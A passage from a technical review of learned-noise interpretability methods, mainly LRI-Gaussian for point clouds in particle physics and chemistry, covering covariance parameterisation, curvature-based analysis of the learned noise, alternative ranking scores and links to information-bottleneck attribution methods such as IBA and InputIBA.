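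Redundant points remain a problem because a weak penalty tends to produce an arbitrary choice between them, as with redundant inputs under Gaussian noise. Suppose the loss rises only if two particular hits are both missing, and α is 0.7. If the rise is 5 times β/n, both hits end with a keep probability of 0.84. If it is 20 times β/n, this even split is unstable, and training ends with one hit at 0.999 and the other at 0.705, barely above the reference α.

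Miao and colleagues advise against setting α below 0.5. Bern(p) is most random at p = 0.5 and becomes steadily less random as p rises above that, so with α at 0.5 or higher, more important points carry less noise. With α = 0.1, an irrelevant point would very likely be dropped, so its noise would be less random than that of a moderately important point with p_v = 0.5. The classifier would also have little to learn from, since a muon leaves about 12 hits on average and only one or two would remain if each were kept with probability α. GSAT's experiments support the advice, since its rankings were usually best with r between 0.5 and 0.9 and often became worse or less stable when r was close to zero. For LRI, Miao and colleagues tried α = 0.5 and α = 0.7.

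### LRI-Gaussian

LRI-Gaussian keeps every point and moves it. The generator has to output a covariance matrix Σ_v for each point, and a network's raw output is usually not a valid one, because a covariance matrix must be symmetric and its eigenvalues must not be negative. Miao and colleagues therefore let the generator output an unrestricted 3 × 3 matrix U_v and two positive numbers a₁ and a₂, and compute

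Σ_v = a₁U_vU_vᵀ + a₂I,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. For any direction x of length 1, the variance of the noise is a₁|U_vᵀx|² + a₂, which is always positive. So a₂ sets a minimum variance in every direction, and U_v adds more variance in some directions than in others. Only Σ_v has a meaning here: doubling U_v and dividing a₁ by four gives the same noise.

The usual way to draw such noise starts with a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix C with CCᵀ = Σ_v, and then multiplies C by a vector of independent standard normal numbers. When the ellipsoid of the noise is very thin, C has diagonal entries close to zero. Rounding errors can make the decomposition fail, and its gradients involve division by those entries. Miao and colleagues found the standard implementation numerically unstable. They avoid the decomposition by drawing two independent vectors s₁ and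 s₂ from N(0, I) and setting

ε_v = √a₁ U_vs₁ + √a₂ s₂.

This has the right covariance. Expanding E[ε_vε_vᵀ] gives a₁U_v E[s₁s₁ᵀ]U_vᵀ + a₂E[s₂s₂ᵀ] plus mixed terms in s₁ and s₂, which average to zero because the two vectors are independent and have mean zero. Both E[s₁s₁ᵀ] and E[s₂s₂ᵀ] equal I, so the covariance is a₁U_vU_vᵀ + a₂I. Sampling this way takes six random numbers per point instead of three.

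The introduction's example, an ellipse with variances 4 and 1, shows how this works in two dimensions. It results from a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1 and a matrix U with first column (1, 1)/√2 and second column zero. Every entry of a₁UUᵀ is then 1.5, and adding I gives the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Each draw is the sum of a displacement with variance 1 in every direction and a displacement with variance 3 along the rising diagonal.

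A training step then takes this form.

1. Build the k-nearest-neighbour graph from the clean positions r_v and run the generator on it to get U_v, a₁ and a₂ for each point.
2. Draw ε_v and move each point to r_v + ε_v.
3. Build a new neighbour graph from the noisy positions.
4. Run the classifier on the noisy positions, the unchanged features and the new graph.
5. Update both networks to reduce

L = cross-entropy + (β/n) Σ_v KL(N(0, Σ_v) ‖ N(0, σI)).

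Here N(0, σI) is the reference noise. After training, the points with the smallest determinant |Σ_v| rank as the most important.

### Why the neighbour graph must change with the noise

Rebuilding the graph in step 3 matters because the old edges reveal information about the clean positions: they connect points that were close together before the noise moved them. Suppose many of the hits on a muon's track have other hits on the same track among their nearest neighbours. Even if the generator scattered these hits widely, the old edges would still trace the track. The classifier could then predict well from the edges, so the loss would penalize large noise only slightly, and the muon hits would rank as unimportant.

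The new graph causes a difficulty of its own, because a list of nearest neighbours changes in jumps. A very small shift usually leaves every list as it was, so no gradient passes through the lists to tell the generator how the noise affected them. Miao and colleagues therefore give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the noisy distance,

w_vu = φ(‖(r_v + ε_v) − (r_u + ε_u)‖),

and the classifier multiplies the information from neighbour u by w_vu. The function φ should decrease with distance. If φ(d) were e^(−d), for instance, moving a neighbour from distance 1.0 to 1.1 would lower its weight from 0.37 to 0.33, and this smooth change carries a gradient. Since all weights are below 1, each point has fewer neighbours in effect, and Miao and colleagues compensate by connecting it to about 1.5k of them. They implement φ as a small ordinary network, which doesn't by itself guarantee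 that the weight always falls with distance.

They measured the effect of this module on ActsTrack, their dataset of Z boson events, with three classifier architectures. The AUC now measures how well the ranking places muon hits above other hits. The last two columns give the percentage of muon hits among the 12 top-ranked hits, which would be 21% for a random ranking.

| Architecture | AUC, with module | AUC, without | Top 12, with module | Top 12, without |
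|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 94.74 | 67.03 | 91.01 | 56.09 |
| Point Transformer | 91.89 | 60.64 | 88.05 | 39.16 |
| EGNN | 94.43 | 82.50 | 90.85 | 78.71 |

On SynMol, a dataset of molecules whose label depends on two chemical groups, scores fell by up to 23 points without the module. The SynMol test used larger reference noise than the main experiments to make the effect easy to see. On ActsTrack the noise was within the usual range, so the losses there are a fair guide to ordinary use. But the test switches the whole module on or off, so it can't separate the harm done by leaked positions from the harm done by missing gradients. Separating them would require a version with a rebuilt graph and no edge weights.

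LRI-Gaussian connects each point to the same number of neighbours however large the noise is. *Geometric Generative Modeling with Noise-Conditioned Graph Networks* (2025) argues that, in networks that generate point sets from noise, the reach of the connections and the resolution of the graph should change with the noise level. The same may be true of explanations, especially at points with large noise, because their nearest neighbours after displacement depend partly on chance.

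### Training schedule and the size of the reference noise

Miao and colleagues either train both networks together from the start or train the classifier alone first. On ActsTrack and SynMol, joint training takes 300 passes through the data, and the alternative is 200 passes for the classifier followed by 100 for both networks. On the other two datasets, joint training takes 100 passes, and the alternative is 50 followed by 50. Training the classifier first makes sense because an untrained classifier doesn't yet depend on any particular point, so nothing would stop the penalty from pulling all points towards the reference noise. But the results for GSAT are mixed. With GIN, starting from a trained classifier raised the AUC from 72.0 to 83.6 on the hardest of the synthetic graphs but lowered it from 99.6 to 97.8 on a set of molecules.

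The schedule, the penalty weight and the reference noise are all tuned by how well the classifier predicts the labels of held-out examples. Tuning them on known muon hits would give better rankings, but a physicist with a new problem would not know in advance which points matter. However, two settings can lead to equally good predictions but different rankings of the points, and this procedure provides no way to choose the better ranking.

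The generator and the classifier can share most of their layers. Miao and colleagues found that sharing did not harm the rankings on simple tasks. They used separate networks for their hardest dataset, PLBind, which involves predicting whether a small molecule binds strongly to a protein.

Coordinates in different datasets have very different sizes, so a σ that suits one dataset would be useless for another. Miao and colleagues fix σ at 1 and multiply all coordinates by a constant c instead of tuning σ. They choose c so that about 5 or 10 per cent of the rescaled coordinates have an absolute value below 1. Reference noise with variance 1 on the rescaled coordinates corresponds to variance 1/c² on the original ones, so a larger c means less noise.

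Rescaling also keeps the penalty manageable. For ActsTrack, c is 200 or 300. Without rescaling, c = 200 would correspond to σ = 0.000025, and a generator starting with a variance of 1 would have a divergence of almost 20,000 in each direction. With rescaling, the same starting variance gives a divergence of zero.

The choice of c also determines what location importance means. For SynMol, c is 10 or 15. The chemistry software that produced the molecules' coordinates works in ångströms, so the reference noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.1 ångström in each coordinate. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. An atom with low location importance on SynMol can therefore move by a small fraction of a bond length, but moving it to the other side of the molecule might still matter a great deal. For PLBind the standard deviation is about 1 ångström, so the rankings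 on the two datasets concern displacements of different sizes.

### Sharing noise between neighbouring amino acids

A chemist may care more about a group of atoms or a region of a protein than about single points. In PLBind, each point of a protein is an amino acid, and Miao and colleagues make neighbouring amino acids share their noise. The Bernoulli version replaces each point's keep-probability with the lowest one in its neighbourhood. The Gaussian version replaces each point's covariance matrix with the one in its neighbourhood that has the largest determinant.

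Both rules give each amino acid the noise of its least important neighbour, so an amino acid can rank highly only if those around it do too. This favours compact regions over isolated high scores. Miao and colleagues report that it helps to find binding sites, though they give no figures for the improvement. The rules suit the benchmark because it counts every amino acid within 15 ångströms of the bound molecule as correct, and these form a compact region. If binding depended on one amino acid among irrelevant neighbours, the rules would rank it low.

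They also suggest averaging the noise within each functional group of a molecule, which would rank groups instead of atoms. This requires defining the groups beforehand, but it avoids spreading noise across the boundary between important and unimportant groups.

### Related designs from 2025

*Learning 3D Anisotropic Noise Distributions Improves Molecular Force Field Modeling* (2025) also learns a covariance matrix for each atom, but its purpose is to train networks that model the forces in molecules. As in LRI-Gaussian, each matrix is the sum of a round part and a directional part. But here the directional part comes from the atom's interactions with other atoms, and distant atoms have almost no influence on it. In rigid or symmetric surroundings, such as an aromatic ring, the noise becomes rounder.

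This design also guarantees that the noise ellipsoids rotate with the molecule. LRI's generator has no such guarantee, because an ordinary network layer outputs U_v. If this layer received the same numbers for a molecule and its rotated copy, the ellipsoids would have the same orientation in both, and the directions would be wrong for at least one of them. This wouldn't affect the ranking by determinant, since turning an ellipsoid doesn't change its volume. A user who wants to interpret the directions can check for this problem by rotating some inputs and comparing the ellipsoids.

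LRI uses fixed reference noise, and Miao and colleagues ask whether the noise distribution could be trainable. *InfoCons* (2025), which divides a point cloud into parts with different levels of influence on the prediction, also learns the reference distribution in its penalty. In LRI, every point has the same reference, whether it lies in a crowded region or far from all others. A learned reference could adapt to these differences in density, but it would make the scores harder to interpret. A point's noise is informative because it departs from a known level. If that level varies from point to point, a small determinant may reflect a low reference instead of a strong effect on the prediction.

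## What the learned covariance matrix measures

In LRI-Gaussian every point has the same reference noise, so differences between the learned covariance matrices come from the classifier and the input. A short calculation shows that, for small noise, these differences depend on the curvature of the classification loss, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as a point moves away from its recorded position.

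### The best covariance matrix for small noise

Take one point of a cloud and move it by a short displacement ε. The loss is then approximately

ℓ(ε) ≈ ℓ(0) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the point's position and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. If ε comes from N(0, Σ), the gradient term averages to zero, which leaves

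E[ℓ(ε)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ½ tr(HΣ).

The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. When H and Σ have the same eigenvectors, tr(HΣ) is the curvature times the noise variance along each eigenvector, summed over all the eigenvectors.

The penalty on the point is β times the divergence from N(0, σI), which equals

(β/2)[tr(Σ)/σ − ln|Σ|] + a constant.

In these formulas β is the weight on a single point's divergence. LRI averages the penalty over the n points of a cloud, so there it is the penalty weight divided by n. Setting the derivative of loss plus penalty to zero gives ½H + (β/2)(I/σ − Σ⁻¹) = 0, and therefore

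Σ* = (I/σ + H/β)⁻¹.

Σ* has the same eigenvectors as H. In a direction with curvature h, the noise variance is 1/(1/σ + h/β). This equals the reference variance σ in a flat direction and half of σ when the curvature is β/σ. In a collision with 109 hits, a penalty weight of 1 comes to about 0.009 per hit, so with σ = 1 a curvature of about 0.009 halves the variance.

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) makes this calculation for noise on a network's weights, to measure how much information the weights hold about the training data. Its formula has 2H in place of H because it leaves out the ½ in front of the trace. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) keeps the ½. *G-TRACER* (2023) reaches the same matrix through an update rule that moves the inverse covariance step by step towards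 a multiple of H plus a multiple of I. All three works concern weights. Applying the formula to the position of an input point is a derivation in which the algebra is unchanged but one of the assumptions no longer holds.

The assumption that H has no negative eigenvalues is true at a minimum of the loss. Training moves the weights towards a minimum but doesn't move the hits, so a hit can easily lie where the loss curves downwards. With σ = β = 1, a curvature of −0.5 gives a variance of 2 and a curvature of −0.9 gives 10, both above the reference. If the curvature is −β/σ or lower, there is no best covariance matrix, because the approximate loss keeps falling as the noise grows. Achille and colleagues warn of the same failure away from a minimum. The true cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so the noise does stop growing somewhere, but the formula doesn't show where. Hits with negative curvature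 may be misleading ones, whose displacement improves the prediction on average.

The formula also assumes that the generator can output any covariance matrix for any point, and that the classifier is fixed. In LRI the classifier adapts to the noise during training, so H describes the classifier at the end of training. The other points of the cloud also move at the same time.

Finally, the noise must be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. For weights, Pitas plotted the loss of small image classifiers along random directions and found it close to a parabola over the range that the noise reached. The evidence for inputs is less reassuring. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, added noise to inputs and compared the spread of the resulting explanations with a linear forecast. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the forecast spread shrank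 with the noise, but the measured spread of gradient-based explanations levelled off and stayed high even at very small noise levels. The plateau disappeared when they removed the network's ReLU activations, which set negative signals to zero and so put kinks in the output. They tested only ten inputs per dataset and did not measure the loss. Still, if a gradient jumps over such short distances, the second derivative at one point predicts little about nearby points.

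### How the penalty weight and the reference variance change the result

Suppose σ = 1 and the loss has curvature 0.1 in one direction and 9.9 in the perpendicular direction. The eigen-ratio in the table is the smaller variance divided by the larger.

| β | Variance where curvature is 0.1 | Variance where curvature is 9.9 | Eigen-ratio | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
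| 1 | 0.909 | 0.092 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.503 | 0.51 | 0.498 |

The ellipse's axes point the same way in all three rows, but its shape changes from very thin to much rounder. As β approaches zero, the eigen-ratio approaches the ratio of the two curvatures, about 0.01. As β grows, the eigen-ratio approaches 1. The eigen-ratio alone therefore doesn't show how much more sensitive the classifier is in one direction than in the other. In the last row, the eigen-ratio is 0.5, but the classifier is 99 times as sensitive in one direction as in the other, measured by curvature.

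Changing β can also change the order of the points. A second point with curvature 2 in both directions has a determinant of 0.0023 at β = 0.1, which is lower than the first point's 0.005, so it ranks as more important. At β = 1 its determinant is 0.111, and the first point ranks higher. The determinant orders points by the product of their curvatures when β is small and by the sum when β is large. A point with one very sensitive direction and one nearly flat one has a large sum but a small product. Miao and colleagues tune β over a hundredfold range, as wide as the one in the table, so their choice of β could affect the ranking of points with unevenly spread curvature.

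The effect of σ is easier to see if the formula is rewritten as

Σ* = σ(I + (σ/β)H)⁻¹.

Only the ratio σ/β affects the shape of the noise and the ranking. Doubling both σ and β doubles every variance and changes nothing else, as long as the noise stays small. When Miao and colleagues raise the scaling constant for collision data from 200 to 300, the reference variance in the original units falls by a factor of 2.25. This has the same effect on the shape of the noise as multiplying β by 2.25.

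### Why very small noise adds nothing to the gradient

A binary classifier computes one number, the logit z, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the label y is 1. Differentiating the cross-entropy twice with respect to a point's position gives

H = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ + (p − y)∇²z.

The first part is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the point moves. The matrix ∇z∇zᵀ has rank one: it turns every vector into a multiple of ∇z and sends every vector at right angles to ∇z to zero. If H consists of this part alone, the noise has variance σ in all directions at right angles to the gradient, and along the gradient it has variance

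1/(1/σ + p(1 − p)|∇z|²/β).

The short axis of the noise then lies along the gradient. In two dimensions, the long axis is perpendicular to the gradient. In three dimensions, there is no single long axis, because all directions perpendicular to the gradient have the same variance.

The gradient also determines the ranking. All points in one cloud share the same p, so the determinant is smallest where the gradient is longest, whatever β and σ are. A physicist could therefore get the same directions and ranking from one gradient of the trained classifier, without a noise generator. This result requires two classes, which all four LRI datasets have. With K classes, the Fisher information can have rank up to K − 1, so a classifier with four or more classes could be sensitive in all three directions of space.

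It is less obvious that the second part of H is negligible. Achille and colleagues drop it for well-trained networks because p − y is close to zero when the classifier predicts the label correctly. This argument is weak for a single input, because high confidence shrinks both parts alike. If y = 1, the second part is −(1 − p)∇²z, and the first part also contains the factor 1 − p.

A better argument for LRI is that the generator never receives the label, so its noise has to suit the average over the labels that such an input can have. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, p − y averages to zero and the second part disappears. This fails if the generator has memorised its training events or the classifier is overconfident, and then the curvature of the logit matters. ReLU layers add no curvature except at their kinks, but the edges in Miao and colleagues' graphs carry distances and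 unit directions between points, which are both curved functions of position.

The factor p(1 − p) also limits comparisons between inputs. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), with σ = 1 and β = 0.1. The variance along the gradient is 0.04 if the classifier is undecided at p = 0.5, 0.10 at p = 0.9 and 0.50 at p = 0.99. A hit in a confidently classified event can therefore have much more noise than a hit with the same gradient in an event the classifier is unsure about. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes the same weighting in a two-layer network, where inputs near the decision boundary contribute most to the Fisher information. Determinants can rank the hits within an event, but a single threshold for all events would partly sort hits by how confidently their event was classified.

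### What averaging over larger noise can add

For Gaussian noise of any size, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to Σ is exactly half the average Hessian over the noisy positions. The best covariance matrix therefore satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I/σ + E[H(r + ε)]/β, with ε drawn from N(0, Σ),

where r is the clean position. This is the earlier formula with the curvature at one position replaced by the average curvature over the region that the noise covers. Since Σ now appears on both sides, there may be several solutions, and training may settle on any of them.

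At each position the Fisher information still has rank one, but the average over positions usually has a higher rank. Suppose the noise moves a hit equally often to two places, where the gradients of the logit are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Without the factor p(1 − p), the two matrices ∇z∇zᵀ have rows (4, 2), (2, 1) and (4, −2), (−2, 1), and their average is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The second entry measures how much the gradient turns within the region. A muon's track bends in the magnetic field, so the gradient of a classifier that has learned the track's shape may well turn in this way as a hit moves along the track. Noise on the other hits has a similar effect, because moving them can turn the gradient at this hit.

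SmoothGrad would average the two gradients to (2, 0), which doesn't show the turn. It can also miss a hit entirely. If a hit lies exactly where the logit is highest, the logit may fall off on both sides of it, with gradient (0, 4) on one side and (0, −4) on the other. The gradient at the hit and the average gradient are then both zero. The average of ∇z∇zᵀ has an entry of 16 across the track, so learned noise would be narrow in that direction and the hit would rank as important.

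In *Task2Vec*, Achille and colleagues learn the noise on the weights for a similar reason. They use it to estimate the Fisher information, because the loss of a deep network is often very irregular at small scales, so a direct computation depends too much on the exact values of the weights.

However, these gains come from averaging over noise, which doesn't have to be learned. One could add fixed round noise to the input of any trained classifier and average ∇z∇zᵀ over the noisy copies. This gives a matrix with eigenvectors and eigenvalues for every point and would be a natural baseline for LRI-Gaussian. With learned noise, by contrast, the size and shape of the region adapt to each point, and the classifier has trained on noisy inputs.

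### The determinant and other ranking scores

LRI-Gaussian ranks points by the determinant |Σ_v|, but other scores can rank the points differently. For example, suppose two points have diagonal covariance matrices, one with entries 1 and 0.01 and the other with entries 0.1 and 0.1. Both determinants are 0.01, so the points tie, but the traces are 1.01 and 0.2.

| Score | Entries 1 and 0.01 | Entries 0.1 and 0.1 | More important |
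|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 0.01 | 0.01 | tie |
| Trace | 1.01 | 0.20 | second point |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.01 | 0.10 | first point |
| Divergence from the reference, σ = 1 | 1.81 | 1.40 | first point |

Low values of the first three scores indicate high importance, as do high values of the divergence. The trace is the total variance of the noise, which Chiaburu and colleagues use to measure the spread of explanations. The direction with the most noise dominates the trace, so a point that can move freely along a line looks unimportant even if it can hardly move sideways. The smallest eigenvalue depends only on the most sensitive direction, so it does not distinguish a point that can hardly move in one direction from a point that can hardly move in any direction.

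If the small-noise formula holds, the first point has curvatures 0 and 99β, and the second has 9β in both directions. The same small round noise would then raise the loss 5.5 times as much on the first point as on the second, although their determinants are equal. The sum of the curvatures, which is β times the trace of Σ⁻¹ − I/σ, is therefore the better measure of how much a small random shift of a hit harms the prediction. The determinant measures how large a region the hit can occupy.

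When H has rank one, every point has variance σ in all directions but one, and all these scores rank the points in the same order. The rankings differ only when points are sensitive in more than one direction, so a difference indicates that the noise contains more than the gradient.

The determinant does have the practical advantage that changing a coordinate's unit doesn't change how the points rank. If the first coordinate is expressed in a unit ten times as large, its variances fall by a factor of 100. The first point's entries become 0.01 and 0.01, and the second point's become 0.001 and 0.1. Both determinants fall by the same factor and still tie, but the trace now ranks the first point as more important. This matters for data such as Tau3Mu, one of the LRI datasets from particle physics. Its two coordinates are the angle around the beam and the pseudorapidity, a function of the angle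 to the beam, and they have no obvious common unit. The advantage holds for a given set of covariance matrices, but training again in the new units would change the matrices themselves, since reference noise that is round in one unit is elongated in another.

### Points that can move together

LRI-Gaussian draws the noise for each point independently. This lets Miao and colleagues write the penalty for a whole cloud as a sum over its points, but the learned covariance matrices then miss part of what the classifier responds to.

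Suppose two points lie on a line at positions a and b, and the loss depends only on the distance a − b, with curvature h. The Hessian for the pair has rows (h, −h) and (−h, h). Moving the points in opposite directions changes the distance and has curvature 2h, while moving both the same way has curvature zero. With σ = 1 and h/β = 4.5, the best joint covariance matrix has variance 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Its rows are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), so each point has variance 0.55. The points' displacements have a correlation of 0.82 because the pair can shift together without changing the loss.

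With independent noise, the entries that link the two points must be zero. Only the diagonal of H then contributes to the loss, and each point gets a variance of 1/(1 + 4.5), or 0.18. The variance would be the same if the classifier depended on each position separately with curvature h and the distance played no special part, so the two variances alone can't distinguish these cases. The variances correctly measure only how far a point can move when the others don't move with it.

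This matters most where shape determines the label. If a classifier uses only the distances between a molecule's atoms, shifting or rotating the whole molecule doesn't change the prediction. Turning a group of atoms about a bond may also leave the prediction unchanged, as long as the distances within the group stay fixed. The separate ellipsoids would show each atom in the group as tightly held and would not show the shared motion. Sharing a covariance matrix between neighbours, as LRI does for amino acids, doesn't help if each neighbour's displacement is still drawn separately.

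A joint covariance matrix for 109 hits in three dimensions has 53,628 free entries, compared with 654 for a separate matrix for each hit. A smaller design would keep the independent noise and add a few shared patterns of displacement, each with its own random size. Each pattern takes 327 numbers, one for each coordinate of each hit. Since the order of the hits has no meaning, the generator would have to output these numbers hit by hit, as it already does for the matrices U_v.

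Some evidence from network weights suggests that modeling correlations in the noise is worthwhile. Pitas studied guarantees on the test error of networks with noisy weights, which are stronger when the weights tolerate more noise. Learning a separate variance for each weight barely improved the guarantees over using one common variance. A noise model that included correlations, based on a simplified estimate of the curvature, improved them significantly for networks with low to medium training error. A point cloud has far fewer positions than a network has weights, so the benefit for point clouds could be smaller or larger.

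### Using the covariance of the data

A covariance matrix can also describe which changes in the input are realistic. In *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022) object that explanation methods such as SmoothGrad add independent noise to features that are correlated in real data, such as neighbouring pixels or certain words in a film review. They instead compute the covariance matrix S from the data, separately for each class, and draw noisy copies of the input x from N(x, S).

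Their starting point is the functional entropy of the class probability f, defined as E[f ln(f/E[f])]. It is zero only if f is constant over the noise. Because it is hard to estimate from samples, they use an upper bound. The functional entropy is at most half the functional Fisher information,

E[∇fᵀS∇f / f].

The score of feature i is the product of the i-th entries of S∇f and ∇f, averaged over the noise, without the division by f. The first factor includes the gradients of all features that vary together with feature i.

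Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If f depends on their sum, with gradient (1, 1), each feature scores 1.9. If f depends on their difference, with gradient (1, −1), each scores only 0.1, because the difference hardly varies in the data. If the features were independent, each would score 1 in both cases. A score can also be negative. With gradient (1, −0.2), the scores are 0.82 and −0.14, because the second feature usually rises with the first and partly cancels its effect.

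Gat and colleagues' method is closely related to LRI. For a binary classifier, the functional Fisher information of the two classes sums to the expected value of tr(FS), where F = p(1 − p)∇z∇zᵀ is the Fisher information from the small-noise calculation. In that calculation, noise with covariance Σ = S would raise the loss by half as much, ½ tr(FΣ). Gat and colleagues hold the covariance fixed and attribute the effect to the features, whereas LRI adjusts the covariance until the effect balances the penalty. The long axes of S are therefore directions in which the data vary a lot, while those of LRI's Σ_v are directions in which the classifier responds little.

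Gat and colleagues report that their scores identify the features behind a prediction better than other sampling-based methods on images, text and audio. The size of S grows with the square of the number of features, so a large S is computationally demanding. They therefore also derive a version that explains some features while the rest stay fixed.

The two uses of a covariance matrix can be combined by replacing LRI's reference noise, N(0, σI), with N(0, S). The small-noise optimum would then be (S⁻¹ + H/β)⁻¹, and the penalty would favour displacements that occur in real data. For molecules with a common skeleton, S could include motions in which several atoms move together. For collisions, S is harder to define because the hits in different events don't correspond to one another.

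## Whether learned noise measures information

For small noise, the covariance matrices in LRI-Gaussian depend on how sharply the loss curves around each point. Miao and colleagues interpret the noise more broadly. They derive LRI's loss from the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, and conclude that LRI tends to extract "minimal sufficient information" for a prediction. On this interpretation, the noise on a hit shows how much information the classifier takes from it. The interpretation also implies that a model that discards everything the label doesn't require should cope well when the rest of the data changes, which experiments can test.

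### From mutual information to a noise penalty

A random draw from eight equally likely collision events has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions identify the event. If a noisy copy of the event narrows the candidates to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the copy supplied 2 bits. Mutual information is this reduction in uncertainty, averaged over all events and all noise. When computed with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

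Let X be the input, Z its noisy version and Y the label. The information bottleneck minimises

−I(Z; Y) + β I(Z; X),

where I is mutual information and β is the penalty weight. The ideal Z contains everything X can reveal about the label and nothing else. Both terms are too hard to compute for a realistic network, so practical methods minimise an upper bound on each. The argument has five steps.

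1. The noise depends only on the input and on chance. If it also depended on the label, Z could contain information about the label that X lacks.
2. The average cross-entropy of any classifier that receives Z is at least H(Y) − I(Z; Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels. Since H(Y) is fixed, cross-entropy can stand in for the first term.
3. Mutual information is an average divergence, I(Z; X) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))]. Here p(z|x) is the distribution of noisy versions of one input, and p(z) is the distribution of noisy versions of all inputs together.
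4. Computing p(z) would require an average over every possible input, so a simpler reference distribution q(z) replaces it. This changes the average divergence to I(Z; X) + KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)). The added term is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on I(Z; X).
5. If the noise and the reference both treat the parts of the input as independent, the bound is a sum with one divergence per part. This sum is the noise penalty.

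Step 4 requires the same q for every input. If q could change with the input, one could set it equal to p(z|x), and the divergence would be zero no matter how much information Z contained about the input.

### Information Bottleneck Attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied this argument to image classifiers that others had already trained. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), adds the noise at a middle layer of the network. Let R be one number, or feature, computed by that layer. IBA replaces it with

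Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from N(μ, s²),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that feature across images. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive pure noise of a familiar size. The reference distribution is N(μ, s²) as well. It is the same for all images, so it satisfies step 4.

Write r = (R − μ)/s for the number of standard deviations by which the feature differs from its mean. The penalty for the feature is then

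−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1].

IBA adds up these penalties over all features at a location, converts the sum to bits and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Two regions with the same noise can have different scores, because the penalty also depends on how far each feature is from its mean. At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.46 bits for a feature at its mean and 2.08 bits for a feature three standard deviations away.

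The penalty is zero only at λ = 0, so a score of zero means that the classifier reaches its prediction with only noise at that location. It therefore doesn't need the information there, although Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use this information when there is no noise. The guarantee is also about a location in the middle layer, not a single pixel, and each feature in that layer already depends on a patch of surrounding pixels.

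Scores above zero are harder to interpret, because the reference treats features as independent. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption generally fails, and they show that its failure can only make the estimate too high. For example, suppose two features always have the same value, drawn from N(0, 1), and λ is 0.5 for both. Each noisy feature alone supplies 0.5 bits about that value, but together they supply only 0.79 bits, because one partly repeats the other. The two penalties add up to 1.28 bits on average. Of the 0.49-bit excess, 0.21 bits come from counting the repeated part twice. The other 0.28 bits arise because an equal mixture of signal and independent noise has only half the variance of the reference.

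Neighbouring locations in an image network often have similar features, so double counting should be common. Its extent probably differs between layers and networks. The method of Schulz and colleagues compares upper bounds, and one region can have a higher bound than another while supplying less information. They nonetheless present the bit as an absolute unit for comparing models, inputs and regions.

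### Noise fitted to each image and noise from a generator

Schulz and colleagues tried both ways of finding the noise, optimising it separately for each image and using a second network that outputs λ for any image. Their results provide the direct comparison that the studies of noise on words and pixels lacked.

For a single image, λ starts at 0.993, so almost all the signal passes at first. The optimisation then runs for ten steps, each using ten noisy copies of the image. The generator trains on the whole training set, and the classifier stays fixed in both cases. The table compares both approaches with SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which scores regions using a network's last convolutional layer.

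| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Object box, ResNet-50 | Object box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to each image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Noise from a generator | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |

The degradation score is the area between two curves of the class score. Both curves come from replacing image tiles with a constant, one starting with the most relevant tile and the other with the least relevant. The object box score is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside a box around the object. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their own methods by the degradation score, so the box scores are the fairer comparison. Fitting the noise to each image gives box scores about 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the generator does, and Schulz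 and colleagues recommend fitting.

Part of the advantage may arise because the optimisation for a single image receives the target class and can place noise on any evidence against it. With the recommended penalty weight, this noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0 to 98.4 per cent. A noisy image can't contain more information about the label than the original, so the extra accuracy must come from the choice of λ. This violates step 1. The generator doesn't receive the label, and its noise reduced accuracy to 66.0 per cent.

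Without smoothing, the individual fit also produces grid artifacts in the noise, because some layers skip part of their input. If an image contains several objects of the same class, the fit may discard some of them because of the same redundancy problem.

LRI's generator doesn't receive the label either, but its classifier adapts to the noise, so the gap in these results may not carry over.

### Moving the bottleneck to the input

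IBA scores are computed at a middle layer and have to be mapped back to the pixels. Enlarging the coarse map blurs it, and makes sense only if locations in the layer correspond to locations in the image. Adding the noise in an earlier layer gives a finer map but makes the Gaussian reference less suitable. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this effect on a picture of a broom. As the noise is moved towards the first layer of VGG-16, the scores spread evenly over the picture and the broom fades from the map. This happens because the penalty overestimates the information in early layers, so the optimisation removes features that the prediction needs.

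Their method, InputIBA, starts from a deep layer, where the Gaussian reference is more reasonable, and works back to the input in three steps.

1. Run IBA on the deep layer. This gives a distribution of noisy features that still supports the prediction.
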